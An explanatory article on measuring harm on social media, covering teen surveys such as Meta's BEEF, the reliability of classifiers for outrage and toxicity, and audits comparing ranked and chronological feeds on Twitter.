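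The index's trends are hard to interpret, partly because the sample for each platform is small. For example, the share of users of Nextdoor, a neighborhood app, who had learned something useful rose by 7.9 points, which was within the margin of error of 8.1. Trends can also reflect changes in who uses a platform. X lost more than a quarter of its monthly American adult users over the period, and one respondent in the earlier survey said that hateful posts about immigrants had convinced them to stop using Twitter. If the people most upset by a feed leave, the rate of bad experiences among the remaining users can fall even if the feed doesn't improve.

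The Neely researchers have since worked with colleagues at Stanford and New York University on a similar survey of 472 Americans aged 13 to 17, which covered 20 services, including email and text messages. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) reports that unwanted contact was most common on Snapchat. Instagram tended to have more unwanted sexual images, more violent or disturbing images, and more content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves. Teenagers said TikTok disrupted their sleep the most. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) reports that lost sleep and negative comparison were both much less common on YouTube than on TikTok and Instagram.

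This survey also included questions about life offline, which provide a baseline that BEEF lacked. More teenagers reported bullying in person than on any single platform, so much of the bullying would remain even if a company eliminated it on its app. Upsetting images and negative comparison were more common online than offline, so life offline does not explain away those results.

With 472 teenage respondents, a rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. For a platform that 200 of them use, the margin would be about 5.5 points, so small differences between platforms could be due to chance.

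### Memory, silence and wording

Nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 told Meta in the 2021 survey that they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the survey was about users' experiences and was not a review of the posts themselves, according to Shepparton News. How much these objections matter depends on the kind of error.

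People remember their own use of an app poorly. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020) compared people's reports of their Facebook use with the company's logs. Answers to the best question they tested had a correlation of 0.42 with actual use, so they accounted for about 18 percent of the variation between people. Respondents overestimated their time on Facebook and underestimated how often they visited. Teenagers and young adults were more likely than others to misreport their time. A sexual message from a stranger is probably easier to remember than forty minutes of scrolling, so these results cast more doubt on answers about compulsive use and frequency than on answers about striking events.

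People also report events from before the period a survey question covers. Someone who received a threat a month ago may say yes to a question about the past week because they want the company to know about it. Meta therefore added the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" to TRIPS, so that people could truthfully report an older experience without inflating the weekly rate. BEEF includes the same answer, copied from TRIPS.

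Asking about a longer period catches rarer events but gives people more time to forget, and a rate for one period can't be converted into a rate for another without further data. If 13 percent of young teenagers receive unwanted advances each week, the share over four weeks could be 13 percent, if the same teenagers receive them every week, or 43 percent, if every teenager has the same chance each week regardless of what happened in the others (1 − 0.87⁴). This is one reason not to compare Instagram's weekly rates with the Neely Center's monthly ones.

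Surveys can miss some harms because users have no specific experience to recall. A person whose opinion of the other political party has slowly worsened may not connect the change with the feed, or may not regard it as a bad experience. The question about negative comparison is difficult for a different reason, because respondents must judge whether other people's posts caused the feeling. A teenager may blame Instagram for unhappiness caused by a bad week at school, or blame herself for unhappiness that the feed contributed to.

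Non-response can push a rate in either direction. Suppose 10 percent of users had a bad experience last week. If 20 percent of them answer the survey but only 10 percent of everyone else do, the measured rate is 18 percent. Weighting the answers by age and country would not correct this, because the people who answered differ from the rest in what the survey measures. An in-app survey also misses people who deleted the app because of what they saw.

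Respondents also dropped out of BEEF, and only 67.5 percent reached the question about age, which came last. If people with upsetting experiences were more likely to quit during the follow-up questions, the rates by age would be too low. Instagram took gender from its own records, which lacked it for 27.2 percent of the sample, so the comparison of girls and boys excludes those people.

The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as who answers it. Meta's *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) describes two of the company's studies of problematic use, its term for use that people struggle to control. The later study found a higher rate because it covered more aspects of the problem, including guilt about social media use. BEEF didn't define an unwanted sexual advance. Its bullying question grouped threats with insults and being left out, so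 the 14.4 percent figure for boys could include very different proportions of each.

People also differ in what they find offensive. A Facebook and Yale University presentation, included in the documents from Senator Blumenthal's office, gives examples of posts that teenagers labeled as bullying. One was an explicit threat to knock someone out the next day. Another read, "I got contacts. No more glasses." The boy who reported it may have known that it mocked him, or he may have pressed the wrong button. Some students in Indonesia told researchers on the same project that they bullied each other for fun. If they would not call this a bad experience, a lower rate of reported bad experiences in Indonesia than in the United States would not show that Indonesian feeds contained less bullying.

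Mosseri's objection is therefore strongest against reading a single rate as a precise count of harmful events, and weaker against comparing answers to the same questions. If people in the holdout group and people using the updated app exaggerate to the same degree, the exaggeration won't create a difference between the groups. Comparisons over time need more care. The Neely team's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* notes that answers reflected events in the news, including Israel's invasion of Gaza, and treats this as evidence that the answers are valid. It is, but it also means that a war can raise a rate without any change in ranking.

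### The gap between surveys and prevalence

Bejar argues that the gap between these survey rates and Meta's tiny prevalence figures shows the company defines harm too narrowly. In his email to Zuckerberg, he gave the example of his 16-year-old daughter, who posted about cars and got the comment "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her but did not come close to breaking a rule. Bejar asked what would follow if rules covered only "a single digit percentage" of what was harming people.

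The size of the gap does not by itself show that the reported experiences were within the rules. Prevalence is a share of views and BEEF gives shares of people, so survey rates of 10 or 20 percent could occur alongside very low prevalence even if every reported experience broke a rule.

Evidence about the posts themselves offers better support. Bejar (2023) says in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that by 2015 Facebook knew that well over 90 percent of the issues people reported did not technically violate its policies. Many of those reports were minor. In the Facebook and Yale research, 71 percent of young teenagers who wanted a photo removed said they just didn't like it, often because it was a bad picture. But Bejar says that in half of the cases teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to outside observers. According to his notes on the documents,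 a Facebook study using 2018 data also found that users rated borderline and violating content as equally harmful.

The email also claimed that only 1 percent of users with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took the content down in 2 percent of those cases. That would mean one removal for every 5,000 people with a bad experience. But the 51.6 percent counted as having a bad experience include people who had crashes or lost passwords, with no post to remove, so the calculation overstates how often Instagram failed to remove something harmful. The low reporting rate still shows why counts of user reports are a poor substitute for a survey.

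Bejar wanted to know what share of these upsetting posts broke a rule, and according to the email, Meta did not know. The share can't be worked out from a general question about the past week, because respondents don't identify the post. The TRIPS team planned to find a way to tie answers to specific content. Researchers can also link people's answers to logs of what they viewed, and Instagram added some viewing data to the BEEF responses.

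Meta denied that it had to choose between user surveys and prevalence. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article about Bejar, Stone called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between the two, and said that the company had acted on the results of both and was still working on both. The article offers some support for this. It reports that after BEEF, Instagram tested telling users that their comment or post had upset people, and that they often deleted it themselves. But it also reports that the company later stopped running the survey behind BEEF and laid off most of the people who had worked on it.

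Stone's reply also omits that Meta publishes prevalence regularly but, as Mosseri said in the deposition, does not share survey results "in general". Outsiders can therefore track whether rule-breaking content takes up more of the feed, but not whether more teenagers feel worse after using the app. Bejar wants the law to require companies to survey teenagers continuously and publish the results every quarter, broken down by age and by where in the app each problem occurred.

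Academics are trying to fill the gap without waiting for the companies. Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026), in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, announce a permanent survey of American teenagers that builds on BEEF and asks about each platform separately. Haidt believes social media is one of the two main causes of the teenage mental health crisis, while Hancock considers it one of many contributing factors. They agree on the survey because it can measure how often teenagers have these experiences without settling how much the experiences contribute to mental illness.

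## Rating posts for outrage, hostility and sensationalism

The Neely Center's survey showed that a third of X users had seen something they considered bad for the world, but it didn't measure how much of the feed such posts took up. To measure that, researchers score each post for a property such as outrage, then count how often users saw the high-scoring ones, whether or not those posts break a rule. The result depends heavily on how the researchers define "outrage".

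### From a word to a number

Researchers start by turning a word such as "outrage" into a construct, a definition precise enough for strangers to apply. In a clip of a screaming protester captioned "This is who they are", the protester is outraged and many viewers will be too, but the caption is calm. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues count the outrage that a post's author expresses. By their definition, the author is responding to a perceived violation of their own morals, feels emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blames someone or wants to see them punished. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) study ragebait, posts intended to provoke anger. The clip could be ragebait even if the person who posted it expresses no outrage.

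The next step is to write guidelines with examples and have several people label the same posts independently. The percentage of posts they agree on is misleading by itself, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In a study by Qi and colleagues, two raters agreed on 78.5 percent of 200 Japanese posts from X. They would have agreed on about 50 percent by chance, so kappa is (0.785 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.57, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

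A model can then label millions of posts, either after training on labeled examples or by following written instructions. Researchers compare its labels with people's labels on posts left out of the training. As with prevalence, they then divide the views of posts with a given label, such as "hostile", by all views.

Many studies skip this last step because outsiders rarely get view counts, and their figures then depend on which posts they collected. Qi and colleagues' classifier flagged 6.42 percent of posts as ragebait in a collection of reposted material but only 2.45 percent in a collection of posts that had received a reply or a quote, and neither figure measures the share of ragebait in users' feeds.

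### Counting words from a list

The simplest method is to count words from a list, which requires no labeled posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, did this for 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. Their lists contained the names of well-known politicians and everyone in Congress, along with some identity words such as "leftist" and "conservative". If a Republican senator's post mentions Nancy Pelosi and "leftist" plans, it counts as having two out-group words. They estimated how shares changed with each extra word, adjusting for factors such as the account's number of followers and whether the post included a picture.

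Each out-group word in a post was associated with about 67 percent more shares, compared with 14 percent for each negative emotion word and 10 percent for each moral-emotional word. Words about the author's own side had no reliable association with shares. The out-group association was stronger for members of Congress (99 percent per word) than for news outlets (41 percent).

Word counts are easy to produce, and anyone with the same list and the same posts will get the same result. But they include mentions of the other side that aren't attacks. One of the most shared Facebook posts from the liberal outlets was a breaking-news line about Donald Trump's impeachment, which counts as out-group language although it is a statement of fact. Word counts also miss attacks that use none of the listed words, so a sneer at "those people" would score zero. Rathje and colleagues' main evidence that the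 words usually signal hostility is that each one was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook. That supports using the count as an average over millions of posts, but it is weak evidence that any single post is hostile.

### Training on labeled examples

Brady and colleagues wanted to separate outrage from other kinds of negativity, so they trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets about five controversies. Most of the tweets were about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and others were about an airline's forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. Five liberals and five conservatives labeled each Kavanaugh tweet, and experts labeled the rest. The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, and a neural network learns which sequences of words go with the outrage label.

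The classifier matched the human labels on 75 percent of tweets. About 44 percent of the tweets contained outrage, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 56 percent of the time. The classifier's F1 score was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that contain outrage, with sensitivity, the share of tweets containing outrage that the classifier flags. Brady and colleagues also replaced one of eight experts with the classifier, and the group's reliability barely changed. That is a fairly easy test to pass, because the other seven experts can outweigh one poor rater.

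The classifier measures something narrower than negative sentiment. Its labels matched those of a general negative-sentiment classifier on only 29 percent of tweets.

Brady and colleagues applied the outrage classifier to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user got twice as many likes and shares as usual for expressing outrage, they expressed 2 to 3 percent more of it the next day. The effect is small, but it suggests one way a ranking that gives angry posts a bigger audience could change what people write. The researchers trust the classifier more for measuring changes over time than for measuring the level of outrage at any one time, since many of its errors would affect both measurements being compared.

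People who label posts can also misread the author. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked authors how outraged they had been and found that observers consistently inferred more outrage than the authors reported. Observers' labels therefore measure how outraged a post looks, which may be more relevant to reader harm but is a poor guide to how angry a platform's users are.

### Perspective, from toxicity to "bridging"

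Toxicity became the most widely used score of this kind, partly because a free tool existed to measure it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the tool, called Perspective, in 2017. A researcher sends it a piece of text and gets back a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. They argue that its definition of toxicity rests on a doubtful assumption that toxic comments are likely to make people leave a discussion, since toxic conversations on Twitter tend to draw more and longer chains of replies than others. Researchers have also used the toxicity score to measure things it was not built for, such as political incivility. On tweets by members of Congress, its F1 score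 for incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any cutoff the researchers chose.

Perspective scores are also hard to average and to compare over time. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real feed, so an average score of 0.1 does not mean that 10 percent of posts are toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49 percent. A study comparing a feed in two years could have mistaken such an update for an improvement in the feed.

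Jigsaw later added experimental scores for more than a dozen other properties. Some are "bridging" attributes, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, which may help people get along across a divide. Others are negative, such as insult, moral outrage and alienation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used these scores to re-rank feeds, and one version of their formula was:

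score = average of bridging attributes − average of negative attributes

Subtracting one average from the other loses information. Suppose a furious but carefully argued post gets 0.5 on both averages, and a bus timetable gets 0 on both. Their final scores are both 0, though only the post might start a fight. Publishing the two averages separately would avoid this.

Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new posts with Perspective or rerun it to check old results. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can at least compare a replacement with it. In their view, no available classifier both keeps a fixed version and states clearly what it measures.

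### Giving a language model a scale

Language models let researchers skip the training step. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from a scale that political scientists use to measure anti-democratic attitudes. Its eight parts include dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. The scale was designed to rate people, not posts, so they rewrote each part as a question about how far a post would promote that attitude in its audience.

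Each part gets a score from 1 to 3, so the total runs from 8 to 24. For dislike of the other party, the rater checks for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets a 1 if it has neither, a 2 if it has one, and a 3 if it has both. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.895; like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Both had helped write the guidelines, so raters who hadn't would probably agree less.

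Jia and colleagues then turned the guidelines into instructions for GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and tested it on 200 of the posts. Its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals and differed from them by 1.2 points on average. The results for individual parts varied much more.

| Part of the scale | GPT-4 matched the researchers | Krippendorff's alpha |
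|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Support for partisan violence | 90.0% | 0.73 |
| Biased view of politicized facts | 56.0% | 0.51 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 97.5% | 0.32 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 72.5% | −0.09 |

The 97.5 percent is lower than a program would have scored by always answering 1, because the researchers had given 99 percent of posts a 1 on that part. The last row is worse than chance. The instructions may partly explain these results, since they required GPT-4 to give a 2 for name-calling or exaggeration even if the post did not support any undemocratic practice. A rude post can therefore gain points on several parts for the same insult. A newer model would follow the instructions more reliably but would not remove this overlap.

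The total is also a prediction of a post's effect on readers. A post that scores 20 looks likely to promote these attitudes, but only an experiment on readers can show whether it does. Jia and colleagues ran such experiments by using the scores to re-rank feeds.

Tests of language models on related tasks give conflicting evidence about which way the models err. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared two commercial models with smaller, specially trained ones at detecting appeals to moral values in tweets and Reddit posts, and reported that the commercial models missed 58 to 90 percent of them. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reported that models found more moral content than human labelers did, and that an independent expert agreed with the models in most of the disputed cases. But the expert reviewed posts where the models had found much more moral content than people had,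 so the review could catch what people had missed but not what the models had missed. Researchers who use a language model to rate posts need to test it on the specific quality they are measuring, because its accuracy on a related one may not carry over.

### Sensationalism and ragebait

Sensationalism has no single agreed definition, and the word covers both clickbait and exaggeration. Clickbait withholds information to make the reader curious. For example, the headline "This fruit stunned doctors" doesn't name the fruit, and a classifier can often detect this from the headline alone. If the article is about mice, the headline also exaggerates, but a classifier would need information from the article to detect that.

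Ragebait works like clickbait but exploits anger instead of curiosity. Qi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, label 20,000 random posts on Japanese X that had drawn a fair amount of engagement, and it classified 4.1 percent as ragebait. That was too few examples to train their final classifier, so they trained a rough detector, used it to pick out 30,000 likely candidates, and had the language model label those too. The final classifier takes a majority vote of three smaller models. It should flag, for example, a post claiming that people who call themselves "neither right-wing nor left-wing" are nearly always right-wing, but not a long complaint about an expensive electric cooker, which is negative though not meant to provoke anyone.

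The classifier matched the language model's labels on 84 percent of test posts. It would probably match human ratings less often, because the two human raters each agreed with the language model's labels only about 75 percent of the time.

Some researchers rate the websites that posts link to instead of the posts themselves. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, describes a study by Mohsen Mosleh, Jennifer Allen and David Rand that used quality ratings for 11,520 news sites. Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7 percent more engagement than posts by the same users linking to high-quality sites. The researchers suggest sensationalism as one reason, but the site ratings can't confirm this because both reliable and unreliable sites publish a mix of sensational and dull articles.

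### Do hostile posts draw more engagement?

In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored about 400,000 YouTube videos that Korean and American news channels posted in 2024. Their classifier uses a video's title and thumbnail image to estimate the probability that the video condemns someone's morals. The table compares videos with a probability of 1 to videos with a probability of 0, after adjusting for channel, video length, month and day of the week.

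| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 4% more | 94% more |
| Likes | 16% more | 128% more |
| Comments | 73% more | 204% more |

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in ragebait on Japanese X, which gained likes at about the same rate as other posts but gained replies and quotes faster. A formula that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, as X's did in the example of the garden and the jibe, would move such posts up the feed.

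All of this evidence is observational, and the subject of a post could explain part of it. Videos about Donald Trump's criminal trial, for example, were among the most condemning in the American sample, but they might have drawn thousands of comments even with mild titles. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to go beyond correlations by analyzing 43,932 headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*. They found that negative language and mentions of group identity each add to a headline's appeal, so headlines with both have more appeal than headlines with only one.

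Like hostility, expressions of solidarity with one's own side can increase engagement. In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) found this effect in posts made after a crisis. Rathje and colleagues found no increase from words about one's own side, but most of their posts came from ordinary political periods, and a word list doesn't distinguish solidarity from a passing mention.

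High engagement also does not show that a ranking algorithm is responsible. In the study of news links, low-quality sites had an engagement advantage even on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. People's own tastes evidently account for some of the effect, so measuring what the ranking adds requires comparing feeds.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

False alarms inflate the measured share of outraged views, just as they inflate prevalence. Suppose that 3 percent of views are truly of outraged posts. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so it flags 80 percent of those views. Its specificity, the share of all other views that it correctly leaves alone, is 95 percent. Out of 100,000 views:

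| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outraged | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Not outraged | 4,850 | 92,150 | 97,000 |
| Total | 7,250 | 92,750 | 100,000 |

The classifier reports 7.25 percent, more than twice the true figure, and two-thirds of the views it flags are false alarms. But anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

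Here that is (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 ÷ 0.75 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the specificity were 94 percent, the same reported figure would correspond to a true share of 1.7 percent, and if it were 96 percent, the true share would be 4.3 percent. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, researchers would need people to label about 1,800 views of posts that do not express outrage.

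Uncorrected classifier errors can also make a real difference between two feeds look small. If 6 percent of posts in a second feed express outrage, the classifier flags 9.5 percent. Outrage is twice as common there as in the first feed, but the flagged share is only 31 percent higher.

Researchers can't assume that a classifier's error rates in a published test will hold for other posts. Half the posts in Qi and colleagues' test were ragebait, and the results imply a specificity of about 82 percent. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 18 percent of posts in a feed with no ragebait, yet it flagged only 6.42 percent of the reposted material. The formula would therefore give a true share below zero. The test was probably unusually hard, since about half of the available non-ragebait posts came from the 30,000 candidates that the rough detector had picked for their resemblance to ragebait.

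A safer method is to have people label random samples of the flagged and unflagged views from the feed in question. In the example, they would find outrage in 33.1 percent of the flagged views and 0.65 percent of the unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of views gives 0.0725 × 0.331 + 0.9275 × 0.0065, which is again 3 percent. This corrects for the model's errors but not for mistakes the labelers make.

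### Is outrage a harm?

After an airline removed a passenger from an overbooked plane and the passenger was injured, a fifth of the tweets Brady and colleagues collected about the incident expressed outrage. Many people would say the airline deserved that outrage. Brady and colleagues note that outrage motivates people to punish wrongdoing and organize for social change, and that researchers can't determine from data whether amplifying it is good or bad. Stray, Baker and colleagues likewise regard conflict as a normal part of democracy that becomes a problem when it turns into hostility toward the other side.

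One reply is to score something more clearly harmful than outrage, such as support for partisan violence, which few people defend and which GPT-4 rated fairly accurately. But a narrower label does not always exclude justified anger. Under Jia and colleagues' guidelines, an angry post about a politician who did take a bribe could get a 2 for dislike of the other party, because emotion alone earns a point. The other reply is to treat an outrage score as a description of the feed, like the share of posts about sport, and to call it a harm measure only where separate evidence shows that such posts make readers worse off. This is easier to defend, but it means a safety report can't rely on an outrage score alone.

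Critics also object that the scores reflect the raters' politics. Brady and colleagues tested this and found that mixed groups of liberals and conservatives were about as reliable as groups from one side (0.69 and 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect). This suggests that the two sides rank tweets similarly. But the statistic doesn't measure any constant difference in strictness, so one side could still have applied the label more freely than the other.

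The evidence of bias by dialect and identity is stronger. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African American English, and that an early version gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man." In another test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. If a classifier's specificity is 95 percent for most posts but 90 percent for posts in African American English, a community that writes in African American English would have a reported toxicity rate of 10 percent, and another community would have a rate of 5 percent, even if neither ever posted anything toxic. Researchers can correct for this by measuring error rates separately for each group, but they need enough labeled posts from each and must know or infer who wrote them.

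Sarcasm and video are technical problems, and models are improving at both. Sarcasm is hard to detect because it may contain no hostile words, as in "Great job, Senator." For video, Park and colleagues found that adding thumbnails to titles raised the average F1 score across their six categories from 0.73 to 0.80 in Korean and from 0.47 to 0.63 in English. Human raters also agreed less about the English videos, with a kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.75 for the Korean ones, perhaps because Korean thumbnails often carry captions that spell out the message. The classifier used only titles and thumbnails, so it could miss shouting in a video with a calm title.

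Scoring each post on its own ignores context, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Perspective gives the same text the same score whether it comes from a friend or a stranger, and classifiers often label a post hateful when it quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to consider who is speaking, who the target is and what came before, but they acknowledge that this requires collecting more personal data. Researchers can avoid some of that collection by asking readers, who already know the context, to rate posts from their own feeds, as an audit of Twitter's ranking did. But readers can't rate millions of posts, and differences in taste affect their ratings as they do surveys.

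## Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one

Suppose 12 percent of the posts in a woman's feed are hostile. The ranking may not be responsible, because she may follow people who write such posts. Amplification is how much more of some content a ranking algorithm shows than a stated baseline feed would. The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. X offers one under its Following tab.

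### Differences and ratios

Suppose 12 of the first 100 posts in the woman's ranked feed are hostile, compared with 8 of the 100 newest posts from accounts she follows. Researchers can express the amplification in two ways:

difference = 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points

ratio = (12% ÷ 8%) − 1 = 50%

Subtracting the share of hostile posts in a user's chronological feed from the share in her ranked feed shows how much more hostility she sees. Dividing that difference by the chronological share gives the relative increase, which shows how strongly the ranking favors hostility. The two measures can give very different impressions of rare content. If the share of posts about self-harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the relative increase is 200 percent but the difference is only 0.2 percentage points. The relative increase can't be calculated for a user whose chronological feed contains no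 such posts, so researchers can average the shares across users before dividing.

### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feed for real Twitter users in February 2023. PNAS Nexus published the audit in 2025. Through a website for paid studies, the researchers recruited American adults who followed at least 50 accounts and opened Twitter several times a week. Participants could take part once in each of four periods, for $10 each time, and 806 people supplied 1,730 usable responses.

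Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it copied the first ten tweets from their ranked home page, so that the participant could not read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to collect the top ten tweets from the participant's chronological feed. They left out ads and private tweets. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both feeds.

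The researchers then shuffled the two sets together and asked participants to rate how angry, anxious, happy and sad each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If participants considered a tweet political, they said how far left or right it leaned, whether it expressed hostility toward someone on the opposite side from its author, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

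For each participant, the researchers averaged the answers for each feed and subtracted the chronological average from the ranked one. They then averaged these differences across participants to get the effect of the ranking. They counted non-political tweets as zero on the political questions.

The last column of the table shows each effect divided by the standard deviation of participants' chronological averages, which is roughly how far a typical person's chronological feed is from the overall average. An effect of 0.47 is therefore about half that distance.

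| Rating | Scale | Chronological | Ranked | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | 0 to 4 | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | 0 to 4 | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Partisanship (2 = far left or far right) | 0 to 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | Share of tweets | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
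| Reader's feelings about the other side | −2 to 2 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | −2 to 2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.08 |

The difference for hostile tweets is 3.1 percentage points, or 36 percent in relative terms. The relative effect on feelings about the other side is smaller. In the chronological feed, 34 percent of political tweets made readers feel worse about the other side, compared with 38 percent in the ranked feed. Most political tweets in both feeds left those feelings unchanged. Readers reported their reaction to each tweet just after reading it, and only experiments that follow people for longer can show whether such reactions add up to lasting dislike.

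Milli and colleagues found that the ranked feed left readers happier than the chronological one did, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected it to reduce those three negative emotions, on the theory that pleasant feeds bring people back.

Readers' own politics could have influenced their ratings, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets. Its labels gave similar effects for hostility (0.25) and the tweet authors' anger (0.55). The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, but the ranked feed made both left-leaning and right-leaning participants feel worse about the other side.

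It is less certain that predicting engagement caused all of these differences. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, about 8 percent of the total, but only 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets artificially, which Musk denied. The audit measured the combined effect of everything that differed between the two feeds, including any such boost.

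### What users said they wanted

Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, which a company could take as evidence that users prefer it. The audit also measured stated preference, or what people say they value, and found very little difference overall. Participants said they wanted 65 percent of the ranked tweets and 63 percent of the chronological ones.

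The chronological feed did better on political tweets. Participants said they did not want 16 percent of the political tweets it showed, compared with 22 percent of those in the ranked feed. They still wanted more than half of the political tweets that the ranking chose.

Milli and colleagues suggest that users disliked the anger and hostility. Users may also have disliked tweets they disagreed with. About 77 percent of participants leaned left, and the ranking raised the right-leaning share of the political tweets that left-leaning participants saw from 8 to 16 percent. Someone may reject a tweet because it is rude or because it supports the other party, and the survey question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

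The researchers then tested what would happen if a feed followed stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets a participant had rated as 1 (wanted), 0 (indifferent) or −1 (not wanted), and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained fewer hostile tweets than Twitter's ranking did, but nearly all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side (for a Democrat, tweets that insult Democrats). Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

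A second version subtracted half a point from hostile tweets, which only broke ties between tweets that otherwise had the same score. A hostile tweet that the participant wanted scored 0.5, below other wanted tweets but above those the participant was indifferent to.

| Feed | Tweets hostile to the other side | Author's anger (0 to 4) | Reader's feelings about the other side (−2 to 2) | Reader wants such tweets (−1 to 1) |
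|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 8.5% | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| Twitter's ranking | 11.6% | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.53 |
| Stated preference | 9.3% | 0.40 | −0.13 | 0.89 |
| Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties | 5.4% | 0.34 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The second version reduced attacks on both sides without showing people fewer tweets they wanted. The high scores in the last column are expected, though, because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers. A platform would have to predict these answers for unrated tweets and would sometimes be wrong. It would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if their feeds had contained more of them.

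Stated preference, like engagement, is an imperfect guide to what is good for someone, because people may tell a researcher they want a more high-minded feed than they would actually read. The audit shows that the choice between engagement and stated preference matters most for political posts.

### Twitter's own comparison

Twitter could compare the feeds on a much larger scale because, when it introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on a chronological feed as a holdout group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

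The study measured reach, the number of users who saw at least one tweet from a given set. A tweet counted as seen if half of it stayed on screen for half a second. An amplification ratio of 100 percent means the tweets reached twice as large a share of the ranked group as of the chronological group.

The researchers applied this to tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gaps were widest in Canada, where the ratio was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

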